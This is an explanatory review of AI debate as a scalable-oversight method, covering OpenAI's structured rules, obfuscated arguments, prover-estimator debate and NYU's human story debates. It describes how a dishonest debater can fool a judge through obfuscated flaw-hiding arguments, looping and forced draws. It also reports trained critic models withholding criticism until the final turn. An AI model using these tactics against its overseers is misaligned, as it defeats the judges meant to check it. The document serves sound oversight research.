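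By then, Barnes and Christiano had switched from debates about whether a claim was true to debates about which answer to a question was better. They made the change because some claims are hard to call true or false, such as "The King of France is bald" when France has no king. Debaters also can't use a badly framed question as an excuse, because they still have to give a more useful answer than their opponent's.

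Barnes and Christiano dealt with complaints about the wording of the original physics problem by letting debaters consult a "question-definer". This person explained what the problem meant without seeing the debate or knowing the answer, so a debater could no longer spend rounds arguing that the problem was underspecified.

A debater has some freedom to mislead even when the verdict is correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of debate with cross-examination in which a debater can win while choosing which true claims to present and how to frame them. Small biases in what the debater reports don't change the verdict, but over many rounds they can reveal a lot about a hidden matter the judge never asked about. Holland and colleagues propose checking for biases that persist across several rounds, which reduces this freedom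 but gives the judge more work.

### Repeated questions and forced draws

Recursion gave debaters a new way to stall, which Barnes and Christiano call looping. If the rules pick a debater at random to choose the next topic, the dishonest debater can choose the same question every time, so the debate never reaches a point that the judge can understand. Barnes and Christiano include looping among the problems they found, but they describe only what a dishonest debater could do and give no example, so they may have worked it out from the rules.

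As a remedy, the researchers made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will do this. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the topic, and if both will, one is picked at random to choose it.

Suppose a debater loses one point for each choice and gains ten for winning the final verdict. An honest debater who needs four choices to reach a clear mistake finishes six points ahead. A dishonest debater who keeps returning to the same question loses a point each time without finding a mistake that would win the points back. The penalty has to be small, because at three points per choice the honest debater would lose twelve points to gain ten.

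Payments require a score that can go up and down, and Barnes and Christiano already needed one for debaters who give probabilities. If an event has a 98% chance of happening, the honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one might say 99.99%. A judge who rewards the answer closer to what happens would pick the dishonest debater 98 times in 100. A logarithmic score penalizes a wrong answer more the more confident it was. It gives the dishonest debater about 0.02 points for each win and takes away about 5.3 for each loss. Overclaiming therefore loses points on average, so an honest debater can express doubt without being at a disadvantage.

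Payments were also meant to prevent deliberate draws. Barnes told Filan that without payments, a dishonest debater could always move the debate to some pointless question that would end in a tie. In the 2019 account, Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might force a draw by delaying or creating confusion, and they suspected that cross-examination might create new opportunities for this. They planned to look for such strategies and change the rules to remove them.

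The idea of payments came up again in May 2026, in the discussion of a post called *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*. Its author, a former competitive debater, was responding to research in which models trained as critics held back their best criticism until the final turn, when nobody could answer it. The post recommends a rule from American policy debate that bars teams from introducing new arguments in their closing speeches. The author discovered OpenAI's work only after publishing the post.

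Policy debate also has a stage called cross-examination, but there the debater who answers knows how the debate has gone so far and can still choose whichever meaning is convenient.

Ethan Elasky, who works on AI debate, suggested in the comments that recursion payments would help with withheld criticism, because a debater could pay for another round to answer it. For free-text debates, he proposed allowing new arguments only in the first speech or in direct response to something new. Another commenter, David Africa, thought human debating was more useful for showing how debate fails, since competitors learn to speak very fast or misuse impressive phrases when judges reward it. The comments included no tests of these proposals.

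Researchers have taken the structured rules in different directions since 2020. Michael and colleagues returned to free text, with quotations and a judge who could take part. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists cross-examination among the protocols it wants researchers to study. Others have focused on recursion. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) designed a protocol in which, under certain assumptions, the honest debater needs only about as much computing power as the opponent. Its guarantee holds only on average across many questions. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further in theory, with a protocol that leads the judge to a flawed subclaim whenever a claim is false.

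This later work addresses a weakness in OpenAI's rules. A debater who gives up points to choose the next topic gets them back only by choosing the part of the argument that contains the mistake. But by December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had seen arguments in which the honest debater knew there was a mistake but couldn't tell where it was.

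## OpenAI's large-argument problem: many plausible subclaims and a hidden flaw

Barnes came across one of these arguments in 2019 while playing both sides of a debate about whether one of two pipes would squirt water further than the other. Barnes was confident that, without friction, the water must go equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. A sound argument for any other answer would have to mention friction or some other energy loss.

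The dishonest side's argument mentioned neither. It relied on the Bernoulli principle, that a fluid flowing at constant height has lower pressure where it moves faster. The principle suggested that one pipe had higher pressure, and higher pressure makes water squirt further. Barnes, playing the honest debater, believed each step and couldn't point to a flaw, but was still fairly sure the conclusion was wrong.

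Neither side was being evasive. The dishonest case was specific, and the honest side knew everything the dishonest side knew because one person played both. But Barnes and colleagues had written their rules assuming that an honest debater could show where a false argument went wrong. If the debater couldn't, the judge had to assume the argument was correct.

A judge might still have preferred the perpetual motion argument because it is simpler, but the team designed the rules so that judges wouldn't have to compare two whole arguments.

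They also worked out how a dishonest debater could win a counting debate in this way. In the debate about primes below a billion, the honest debater always knew which half of the range had a false count. Suppose the debaters can count exactly only over small ranges and must estimate over larger ones, though both know the correct total. The dishonest debater overstates the total by 1,000, adding 500 to each half. The honest debater has only estimates for the halves, so they pick one at random, and the excess in dispute falls to 500, then 250, then 125. After 20 rounds the range contains only about a thousand numbers, which both debaters can count. The excess for a range that size averages about a thousandth of a prime, so if the estimates were good, the dishonest debater's count is almost certainly right.

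### A flaw in every physics question

Barnes and Christiano used the term "obfuscated argument" for a long false argument whose flaw neither debater can locate, though both know the conclusion is wrong. In December 2020 they reported that, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they had been studying.

Irving and others had warned several years earlier that debate might fail if finding the best move took too much computing power. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often create this problem in an ordinary debate between people, using arguments that were hard to tell apart from honest ones.

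OpenAI's researchers published example arguments for three problems, about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each argument is a tree with the wrong answer at the top, supported by two or more subclaims, which are supported by further subclaims down to the final claims, or leaves. Near the top, it isn't clear which branch contains the mistake, and the researchers knew of no easy way to find it except to read every claim.

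They showed they could construct such arguments but did not report how often judges accepted them. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, Barnes replied that the team had not tested this systematically. Barnes added that people may not be naturally good at this tactic, even if a machine learning model could be.

### Building the argument from even chances

A dishonest debater builds an obfuscated argument by looking for a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say, and it should give real support to the answer if the judge accepts it. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that the answer follows from it. If the opponent challenges either point, the debater defends it with another subclaim chosen in the same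 way.

Suppose two debaters know that a bakery lost money over the year but haven't seen the monthly figures. The dishonest debater claims that the bakery was in profit at the end of June, and that if it was in profit then, it made a profit for the year. The first claim is false if the bakery wasn't in profit by then, and the second is false if it was, because it must have lost the money later. The honest debater knows that one of the claims is wrong but has to guess which one to attack.

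Barnes and Christiano show in formal logic that a debater can keep doing this indefinitely. In logic, "P implies Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. Let F be the false conclusion that the dishonest debater must defend, and let A, B and C be unrelated statements that are each 50% likely to be true. The debater argues that A is true and that A implies F, and supports these with four statements:

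1. B implies A.
2. (B implies A) implies A.
3. C implies (A implies F).
4. (C implies (A implies F)) implies (A implies F).

Statements 1 and 2 together prove A, and statements 3 and 4 prove that A implies F. The logic is valid, so at least one of the four statements must be false. In fact exactly one is false, and which one depends on A, B and C:

| A | B | C | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
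| False | True | Either | 1 |
| False | False | Either | 2 |
| True | Either | True | 3 |
| True | Either | False | 4 |

For example, if A is true, then "A implies F" is false because F is false. If C is also true, statement 3 is the false one because it leads from something true to something false.

Each row of the table is equally likely, so a debater who can't find out whether A, B and C are true knows only that each statement has a one in four chance of being false.

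The dishonest debater can support each of the four statements with two more, making eight, and then repeat the process. After *d* levels there are 2^*d* statements, only one of which is false. At ten levels there are 1,024, so an honest debater who picks a branch at random in each round will reach the false statement about once in 1,000 debates. In the rest, the judge examines a true statement and the dishonest debater wins.

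### Why the judge needs 99% confidence

Long honest arguments are also hard to judge. Barnes and Christiano drew partial trees for two of them, and each had around 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the leaves, the debaters barely disagreed. The honest debater was almost 100% sure of a claim, and the dishonest debater never put it below about 96%.

If an argument needs 30 claims to be true and each has an independent 4% chance of being false, the argument has only about a 29% chance of being sound. The dishonest debater can therefore accept that each claim is very likely true and still reject the conclusion.

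Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9% probability, the dishonest debater gives it 96%, and the judge has to decide which estimate is better. Under the logarithmic score that Barnes and Christiano used for probabilities, the honest debater wins only if the judge is about 99% confident in the claim. Even a judge who is 97% confident favours the dishonest debater. Barnes and Christiano found that honest debaters often needed judges to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

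### Why the structured rules don't help

Recursion narrows the debate to one subclaim, but someone has to choose it. The honest debater can only guess which one contains the flaw, and if the dishonest debater chooses, almost any choice will lead to a true claim.

Cross-examination works against debaters who change what they mean. But in an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater can define every term and stick to the definitions, so earlier copies of that debater will give consistent answers. Asking a copy where the mistake is won't help either, because the copy doesn't know.

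The added question about which answer is better was meant for cases where the subclaims are true but don't support the answer. In the logic example, the subclaims do support the answer, but one of them is false.

Barnes and Christiano let debaters state how likely a claim is if the opponent's earlier claims are true, so that honest debaters could express what they know in this situation. In the bakery debate, the honest debater would give a 50% chance that the bakery was in profit in June and, if it was, a 0% chance that it made a profit for the year. This position is consistent, but to accept it the judge has to believe that the bakery lost money over the year, which is what the debate was about.

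### Why "show me the error" is not a fair test

A judge might tell anyone who suspects a mistake to point it out. This would be fair if debaters could always find the mistakes in false arguments, but otherwise a dishonest debater can win with an argument too long for anyone to check.

If the judge instead accepted the reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, a dishonest debater could say the same about any long honest argument. In both cases, one debater would call the argument sound and the other would say it probably contains an error, so the exchange wouldn't show the judge who was honest. Spot checks would hardly help, because nearly every claim in the dishonest argument is also true.

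Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know isn't prime, although its factors are too hard to find. The honest debater says that a mathematical test shows it has factors, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. To say which claim is false, the honest debater would have to know where the factors are. The dishonest debater can reply that the proof of the test must also contain a mistake that neither debater can locate.

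In this case the honest debater could probably persuade the judge. Checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so if the proof had a mistake, someone should have been able to show it. The researchers didn't expect this particular argument to defeat debate, but they saw no similar way to tell the physics arguments apart.

OpenAI's researchers considered whether dishonest arguments could be identified by their length. But an honest argument about three icebergs already had more than 20 claims when only one branch had reached a leaf. Its writer expected to lose if the judge examined one particular claim, and thought that part of the argument would need to be rebuilt around all the forces on the iceberg.

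Honest debaters may argue for an answer with reasons other than the ones that convinced them, so this isn't a reliable sign of dishonesty either. A physicist, for example, may see the answer through intuitions and shortcuts that a layperson has no reason to trust. In a debate, the physicist has to justify those intuitions or replace them with a long argument that they never needed themselves.

### The difference from stalling

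When a debater stalls, the honest debater knows which claim to challenge but can't get the other debater to discuss it. A debater with an obfuscated argument can answer every question and discuss any claim, because the honest debater doesn't know which one is false. A judge watching for evasion would have nothing to penalize, although the debate can still end before the debaters reach the false claim.

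Debaters can also use the tactic without structured rules. Barnes and Christiano give examples from free-text debates, including one where a debater explained an argument while their opponent questioned it. They were less sure how much the tactic helped in these debates, because dishonest debaters already had many other tactics.

### Debating the argument itself, or writing it all down

Readers of the December 2020 account suggested two remedies. One was to let the honest debater start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was suspect. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step but worried that the honest debater couldn't justify the suspicion. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems might feel that one approach is messier than another, but a judge who hasn't solved them can't check that feeling.

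Barnes thought debate was poorly suited to knowledge that comes from finding patterns in data rather than from reasoning step by step. Barnes and Christiano had begun looking at ways to trust what a model learns from data without verifying each conclusion by debate.

The other suggestion was to make both debaters write their full arguments in advance, in language the judge could understand. Each would read the other's text and quote passages that contradicted each other or lacked support. Barnes said this would work and was close to how debate might run in practice, but only if the whole argument was short enough to write down.

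That restriction gives up much of debate's original appeal, which was the hope that debaters could settle a question by exploring a small part of an argument far too large to write out. In the mathematical model, if the debaters have limited computing power, requiring full arguments reduces what debate can verify from PSPACE to MA, roughly the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to check quickly with the help of random choices. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check every step doesn't need a complicated debate, because they could train a model to imitate a human checker and run it over both arguments.

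Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras nevertheless took this route in their doubly-efficient protocols of 2023, which avoid obfuscated arguments by making debaters write everything out.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust a debate only if a random search would find the flaw in a false argument. The argument has to be small enough for the search to find a single mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn it. They believed many important decisions have no such argument behind them. They wrote that an expert may be right to be 90% confident in an answer without being able to give a layperson an argument that justifies the same confidence.

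### Why the New York debates may have avoided it

At New York University, Michael and colleagues watched for the problem in their 2023 debates about short stories and did not find it significant. They caution that OpenAI's debates differed from theirs in many ways. OpenAI's debates had a recursive structure but no questions from the judge and no quotations, and the team had chosen tricky questions to find the limits of debate on a small scale.

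The quotations may matter most, because a false claim about a story often conflicts with a line in the text, and the honest debater can search the whole story for it. The physics debaters had no text that contained the mistake. The judge's questions may also have helped by drawing attention to steps that sounded weak.

The dishonest debaters in New York may also never have thought of the tactic. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies or given up on them too easily. The Bernoulli argument came from someone who knew the weaknesses of debate well and was trying to find more. The New York result is therefore good evidence that skilled debaters don't routinely fall into obfuscated arguments when discussing stories, but only weak evidence of what a model trained to win would do.

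Michael and colleagues suggest a fallback for debates that become too complex. The judge reports a probability and can stay near 50% if neither side has been informative. In the worst case, judges could decide only when one side has proved its point. An argument would then no longer win just because the opponent couldn't refute it, but some questions would go unanswered.

### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

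In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced prover-estimator debate, in which the honest side doesn't need to locate the flaw. One debater, the prover, answers the question and breaks the answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim for the next round and says whether the estimate was too high or too low. In the last round, the judge checks a claim directly.

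The prover earns points for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error and loses points for a wrong prediction. The larger the error, the more points it earns or loses.

In the logic example, the estimator can't determine which of the four statements is false, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true, and a zero chance that all four are true. If the prover picks a statement at random and claims that 75% is too low, it gains 0.25 points when the statement is true, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 points when it is false. On average, the prover gains nothing. The same happens with 1,024 statements if the estimator gives each a probability of 1,023/1,024.

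A prover that knew which subclaim was false could gain reward by picking it and saying the estimator's probability for it was too high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can choose probabilities that, on average, the prover can't tell from the truth. The prover also receives a small reward when its answer to the original question agrees with the estimator's. Since the prover can't gain reward from the subclaims, it does best by answering correctly.

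The proof works only if each round has few subclaims, because the bound on the estimator's computing power grows about eightfold with each added subclaim. The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability, a condition on honest arguments. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses a corrected definition.

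### The stability assumption

Stability matters because the estimator can defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting every subclaim. If an argument needs all 100 of its subclaims to be true, a 1% doubt about each is compatible with certainty that one is false, and the prover gains little by correcting any single estimate.

An honest prover therefore needs an argument that survives small errors. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most *ε*. The argument is *ρ*-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most *ρε*, however the errors are related. For the argument with 100 necessary subclaims, *ρ* is 100.

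Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two-thirds of all studies support the drug, the majority would disappear only if the results of a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, were reversed. So *ρ* is 4, however many studies there are.

If the prover has no stable argument, the estimator can defeat the claim whether it is true or false. The researchers accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated one. Mathematical proofs are often unstable because one bad step can ruin them, so the paper suggests having software check every step.

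In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what an AI developer would have to show to argue that debate training had made a system safe. One of their main assumptions is that the debate protocol avoids obfuscated arguments, and they rely on prover-estimator debate for this. They note that prover-estimator debate wouldn't be very useful if a large share of the relevant questions lacked stable arguments, but nobody has measured that share.

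The October 2026 protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* makes the stability condition an explicit rule, so a debater who offers an argument that is too sensitive to small errors loses at once. If a debater claims that 50 of 99 papers support a conclusion, one mistaken paper would reverse the majority, so the opponent can object. If the debater claims that two-thirds support it, the opponent picks one of those papers at random. If the conclusion is false, the opponent has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

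The paper also proves that better rules can't remove the restriction if the judge can only check claims one at a time. When 1,024 separate claims, arranged in ten levels of pairs, must all be true, the paper's bound implies that a judge who wants to be right at least 90% of the time must check at least 820 of them, even with an honest debater's help.

### A first test with trained models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of questions about long texts. Both roles started as copies of the small open model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The prover defended a proposed answer by breaking it into subclaims, and the estimator, which also had the text, assigned each subclaim a probability. Larger models, gpt-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge. They checked the final claims several times, and the majority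 verdict counted.

Training ran for up to 100 steps, with three debates per question at each step. The estimator learned at every step from the gap between its probabilities and the larger models' verdicts. Reinforcement learning updated the prover only every fifth step, to give the estimator time to adapt.

Neither model clearly improved. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%, and its probabilities remained erratic. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model's stayed almost flat. Versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did little better, with average rewards near zero. The 8-billion-parameter version took four days to run 120 steps.

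A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model helps explain this. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout. A prover that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't learn to argue honestly or to exploit an estimator's errors.

Guan and Hou interpret the results as a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models learn in training. They also say the models settle into strategies that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. But the flat measurements suggest that the prover learned almost nothing, and the cause is at least as likely to be small models with little training as a fault in the protocol.

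The experiment also provides little evidence about obfuscated arguments. To save computing power, Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow, which ruled out the long chains of subclaims in which a flaw is hard to find. They didn't plant hidden flaws or measure whether the prover produced any.

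## Human debates about short stories at New York University

Researchers at New York University started with hardly any debate rules, unlike OpenAI's team, which had kept adding them. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read stories from QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, using at most 500 characters and up to three snippets from the story. The writers didn't see each other's arguments. Each time a judge picked the answer a writer had defended, the writer earned 10 cents if it was right and 50 cents if it was wrong.

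The judges were 194 Mechanical Turk workers, who had 90 seconds per question. They could always skim the story, and for some questions they also saw the snippets, or the snippets and the arguments. The snippets improved their accuracy, but adding the arguments didn't improve it further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and was the one careful readers found most tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with snippets, and 71.7% with snippets and arguments.

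Judges were also slightly more likely to choose an answer if its argument was longer or had more snippets, so a writer could gain a little by adding material of any kind. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 workers said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) then had other writers reply to each argument. They chose 16 judges who had done well in a pilot and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. With ordinary incentives, judges who saw only the story and snippets were right 74.8% of the time. Those who also read the arguments and replies were right 72.2% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

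One question was about an alien ship's main concern. The right answer was delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong answer differed only in naming bounty hunters as the recipients. The honest writer pointed out that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The opponent called this argument deceptive, said that context clues made the masters "likely bounty hunters", and quoted lines suggesting a trap. The debate ended there, so nobody could ask which clue pointed to bounty hunters.

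The researchers read all the arguments for four stories and found that writers defending wrong answers sometimes took facts out of context or lied. These writers never had to defend what they said, but 85% of their replies clearly addressed the argument they were attacking.

Michael and colleagues thought the earlier debates might have failed because debaters knew which turn was the last and could make a false claim in it that their opponent couldn't rebut. They also suspected that the judges' inability to ask questions contributed, and that judges may have relied on skimming the story instead of reading the arguments. Their own experiment changed all three conditions at once, so its better results don't show which change mattered most.

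### The rules of the 2023 debates

Michael and colleagues collected their debates between February and August 2023. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The researchers chose questions whose answers depended on more than a sentence or two of the story, so that a single quotation would rarely settle them.

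The judge first gives each answer a probability. Each debater then writes an opening of up to 750 characters, of which 250 may be verified quotes. A round can therefore reveal at most 1.8% of an average story. The judge replies with comments and questions, gives new probabilities that the debaters can see, and either ends the debate or accepts a small penalty for another round.

The debaters write their openings at the same time, as in OpenAI's structured debates, so the dishonest debater can't spend the first turn on counter-questions. After the openings, they take turns because the researchers found that this kept the discussion on one thread. Taking turns also gives the same debater the last word in every round. One judge wondered whether a debater seemed better only because they had spoken second.

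The software hides both speeches from the judge until both are ready. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and a judge who noticed this could have identified them without reading the arguments. The rule removes that clue but doesn't discourage delay.

The researchers let judges speak because of problems in some pilot debates in autumn 2022, where the judge stayed silent and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Debaters weren't sure whether they had refuted a point, and an opponent could bait them into arguing about the same thing repeatedly. Judges had basic misunderstandings that nobody corrected. Some debates also ended too early, because honest debaters who knew the story overestimated how convincing they had been.

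A judge who gives probabilities after every round makes this kind of stalling harder, because an honest debater can see whether the judge has accepted a point and either move on or explain it again. Michael and colleagues give no figures for the pilots, which they first ran among themselves, so their claim that judge questions help is based on their impressions.

### The price of another round

The judge's score is log₂ *p* − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chooses to continue. A judge who stops at the first opportunity scores 0 if they gave the right answer 100%, −1 if they gave it 50%, and about −3.3 if they gave it 10%.

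Suppose a judge who is 90% confident is right 90% of the time. The expected score is 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1, or about −0.47. At 92%, it is about −0.40. This increase of about 0.07 exceeds the 0.05 deducted for an extra round, so another round raises the expected score even if the judge expects to become only slightly more certain.

An undecided judge needs to expect a bigger change in confidence from another round than a judge who already leans toward one answer. At 50% confidence, another round is worthwhile only if the judge expects it to bring them to about 64%. A debater who keeps the discussion muddled therefore gives the judge some reason to stop near 50%.

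A dishonest debater who expects to lose does well if the judge stops at 50%. A debater's score is the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, so it is −1 if the judge stops at 50% but about −6.6 if the judge gives the answer 1%. OpenAI's researchers had worried about forced draws for a similar reason.

The researchers chose not to penalize debaters for extra rounds because a debater who expected to lose might make a worse argument to lose sooner. OpenAI's later rules did penalize debaters for choosing the next topic. In the New York debates, a debater who wasted a turn received no direct penalty but couldn't be sure of getting another turn.

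The penalty may have encouraged judges to stop before a debater had answered, although the researchers had set it low to avoid this. Judges often stopped too early, even though they were paid by the hour, regardless of their scores. Michael and colleagues suspect that judging another round took time and effort that their formula didn't include.

### How wrong answers won

The judges got 84% of 154 debates right, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story. Since some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, the researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%.

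The two best judges, who both co-wrote the paper, were right in all 36 of their debates. The other judges were right about 80% of the time. All the judges could argue the dishonest side in other debates, and they met regularly to discuss what had gone wrong, so they probably knew more about the tactics than a newcomer would.

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of each wrong verdict, often giving a debate more than one label. Their percentages are based on only about 24 wrong verdicts, given an accuracy of 84%. The last column separates what dishonest debaters did from mistakes they could exploit.

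| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts | Approximate number | Tactic or opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest debater didn't use important evidence | 46% | 11 | Opening |
| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% | 9 | Opening |
| Dishonest debater played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 | Tactic |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 | Opening |
| Honest debater didn't respond to the opponent | 21% | 5 | Opening |
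| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 | Opening |
| Judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 2 | Opening |

The researchers call the fifth cause a lack of clash, meaning that a debater doesn't respond directly to the opponent. They list it among the honest debaters' errors, so the 21% doesn't measure how often dishonest debaters dodged. None of their labels covers a dishonest debater who ignored a question or gave a vague answer, so the figures can't show how often dishonest debaters tried evasion or how often they won with it.

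They do show why a dishonest debater could often win without evading anything. The dishonest debater doesn't have to explain the decisive line if the honest debater never quotes it, and neither side has to answer questions if the judge ends the debate after the openings.

Playing to a false intuition is the only clear tactic in the table. Judges almost always started near 50%, so they rarely had an opinion about the answer. But they had expectations about how people in stories behave, and a wrong answer can match those expectations better than the right one.

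Debate has also had limited success in correcting false beliefs that people already hold. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, judges read three-round debates about little-known scientific and technological developments and could not ask questions. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%.

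### The invoice in "The Cool War"

In one debate in the paper's appendix, a judge overcomes an attractive wrong answer. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy called Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans. The honest debater says Pashkov wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans, while the dishonest debater says he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans.

The dishonest debater has a strong quotation from the story, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans that he favours "any disturbance close to the United States". The line is real and fits what most people know about the Cold War. The debater then skips ahead to a line about what ammunition the Cubans need. The honest debater quotes a later report that the Cubans have been caught and say "a fat little Russian" framed them.

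After the openings, the judge assigns the wrong answer a 70% probability, partly from mistakenly thinking that the honest debater's evidence doesn't mention arms. The judge then asks the honest debater to show that the fat little Russian is Pashkov. The judge also asks the dishonest debater whether they agree with the opponent's account, and requests the whole passage between the two lines they quoted.

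The honest debater quotes Pashkov describing himself as short and fat. The dishonest debater says they can't see why an ambulance in the opponent's account is relevant, complains that the opponent's argument has little content, and quotes a friendly exchange from the end of the sale. They neither supply the passage nor say whether they accept the opponent's account.

The judge moves to 60% for the right answer and asks for the passage again. This time the dishonest debater quotes part of it, saying it is too long to quote in full. In the lines they had skipped, Pashkov rests his elbow on an invoice, which is in his pocket moments later. The honest debater quotes a scene in which Pashkov leaves the invoice in a stolen car, and another in which an officer blames the Cubans for the car. The judge ends the debate at 99% for the right answer, noting that the dishonest debater hasn't contested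 any of this evidence.

The dishonest debater's first two quotations were accurate but left out the evidence of a frame-up that lay between them in the story. The omission may have been only to save space, since quotes were limited to 250 characters a turn, although in the second round the debater had room for another quotation and chose one that suited their case.

The judge hadn't read the story and couldn't have known that the missing lines mattered. But verified quotes include numbers that show their position in the text, so the judge could see the gap and ask for those lines. A physics debate has no such numbers to show the judge which step a debater has skipped.

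### Judges who stopped too soon

In a debate about another story, "The Avenger", the judge didn't ask for more. In the story, a superhuman, Robert, has killed Peter, a scientist who helped create him. The question is what the reader understands about the opening scene by the end of the story. The honest debater says Robert has mixed feelings and quotes a line about a tear on his cheek. The dishonest debater says Robert has embraced cold logic, and quotes a later speech in which Robert calls himself a being of logic who doesn't understand joy or love.

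Both debaters wrote their openings at the same time, so the dishonest debater hasn't yet had to explain the tear. The judge objects that the honest debater relies on early information, although the question is about the opening scene. The judge then says there probably won't be any follow-up, though only the judge could decide that, and ends the debate with 70% on the wrong answer. Under the scoring rule, another round would have been worthwhile if the judge expected to reach about 74% confidence.

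A judge who stops early can still be right. In one of the five debates that Michael and colleagues picked at random for their appendix, the judge stopped after the openings with 99% confidence and was correct. They don't report how many single-round verdicts were correct, so their figures don't show how much more often judges who stopped after one round were wrong.

The researchers suggest either requiring at least one more round after the openings and after any change of mind, or giving judges a bigger reward for being correct. They tested neither idea. The extra-round requirement would have applied to about eight of the 24 wrong verdicts. In the debate about "The Avenger", it would have let the honest debater ask about the tear.

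An extra round wouldn't always help, because the dishonest debater gets another turn too. In the two-turn debates of 2022, both sides could reply, and the debates still didn't help judges. Michael and colleagues think it matters more that debaters don't know when the debate will end, because the opponent might then always get a chance to answer a false claim. A compulsory second round would preserve this uncertainty only if the judge could still ask for a third.

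### What happened when judges caught a lie

The researchers told judges only to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct, but judges usually turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. This norm developed in a group that regularly discussed its failed debates.

Such a norm could encourage evasion on its own, since a debater who says nothing definite is hard to catch in a lie. But judges also penalised missing evidence. In a debate about the story "Cosmic Yo-Yo", the debaters argue over what gives a woman called Starre the right to claim an asteroid. The honest debater quotes a line saying that small asteroids belong to whoever is on them. The dishonest debater says her grandfather bought it for her, and gives many verified quotes of people's names but none about a purchase.

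The judge asks for a response to the honest debater's quotation. The dishonest debater says that Starre was lying and that the purchase is abundantly clear. When the judge asks for evidence of both claims, the debater quotes a line about rich men holding weddings on asteroids. The judge then assigns 99% probability to the right answer, because there is still no evidence of the purchase. Verified quotes had made the dishonest debater's speech look well supported, but the judge's one specific request showed that its main claim had no support.

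The norm against lying can also help a dishonest debater, as it did in a debate about "Jupiter's Joke". In the story, Casey Ritter takes emeralds to scorpion-like creatures on Jupiter. The dishonest debater said the creatures were tricking Ritter and planned to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom. The honest debater said the joke was that the creatures were less dangerous than Ritter had feared.

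The judge asks for evidence of the plan to take Ritter hostage. The dishonest debater admits that there is no direct evidence and blames this on the story being cut off too early. They then quote lines showing that the creatures' queen is fierce, loves jewels and dislikes humans, which is plausible but doesn't show that the plan exists. Finally, they accuse the honest debater of lying about where the emeralds were hidden.

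The honest debater had mistakenly said the emeralds were already on Jupiter, when they were on Mars. They apologise for reading too quickly and point out that there is still no evidence of a trick or a ransom. The dishonest debater never supports the ransom claim. The judge nevertheless treats the mistake as a second "flat-out lie", says it alone is enough to decide the debate, and gives the wrong answer a 90% probability.

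In a debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the question was whether Perat, a telepath, trusted Evelyn because she had fooled him. The honest debater correctly argued that he did, but lied by denying that Evelyn had shot her father. The debaters then spent several turns on who fired the gun. The judge had noticed that the dishonest debater couldn't show that Perat had read Evelyn's true thoughts, but gave the wrong answer a 99% probability after deciding that the honest debater was wrong about the shooting.

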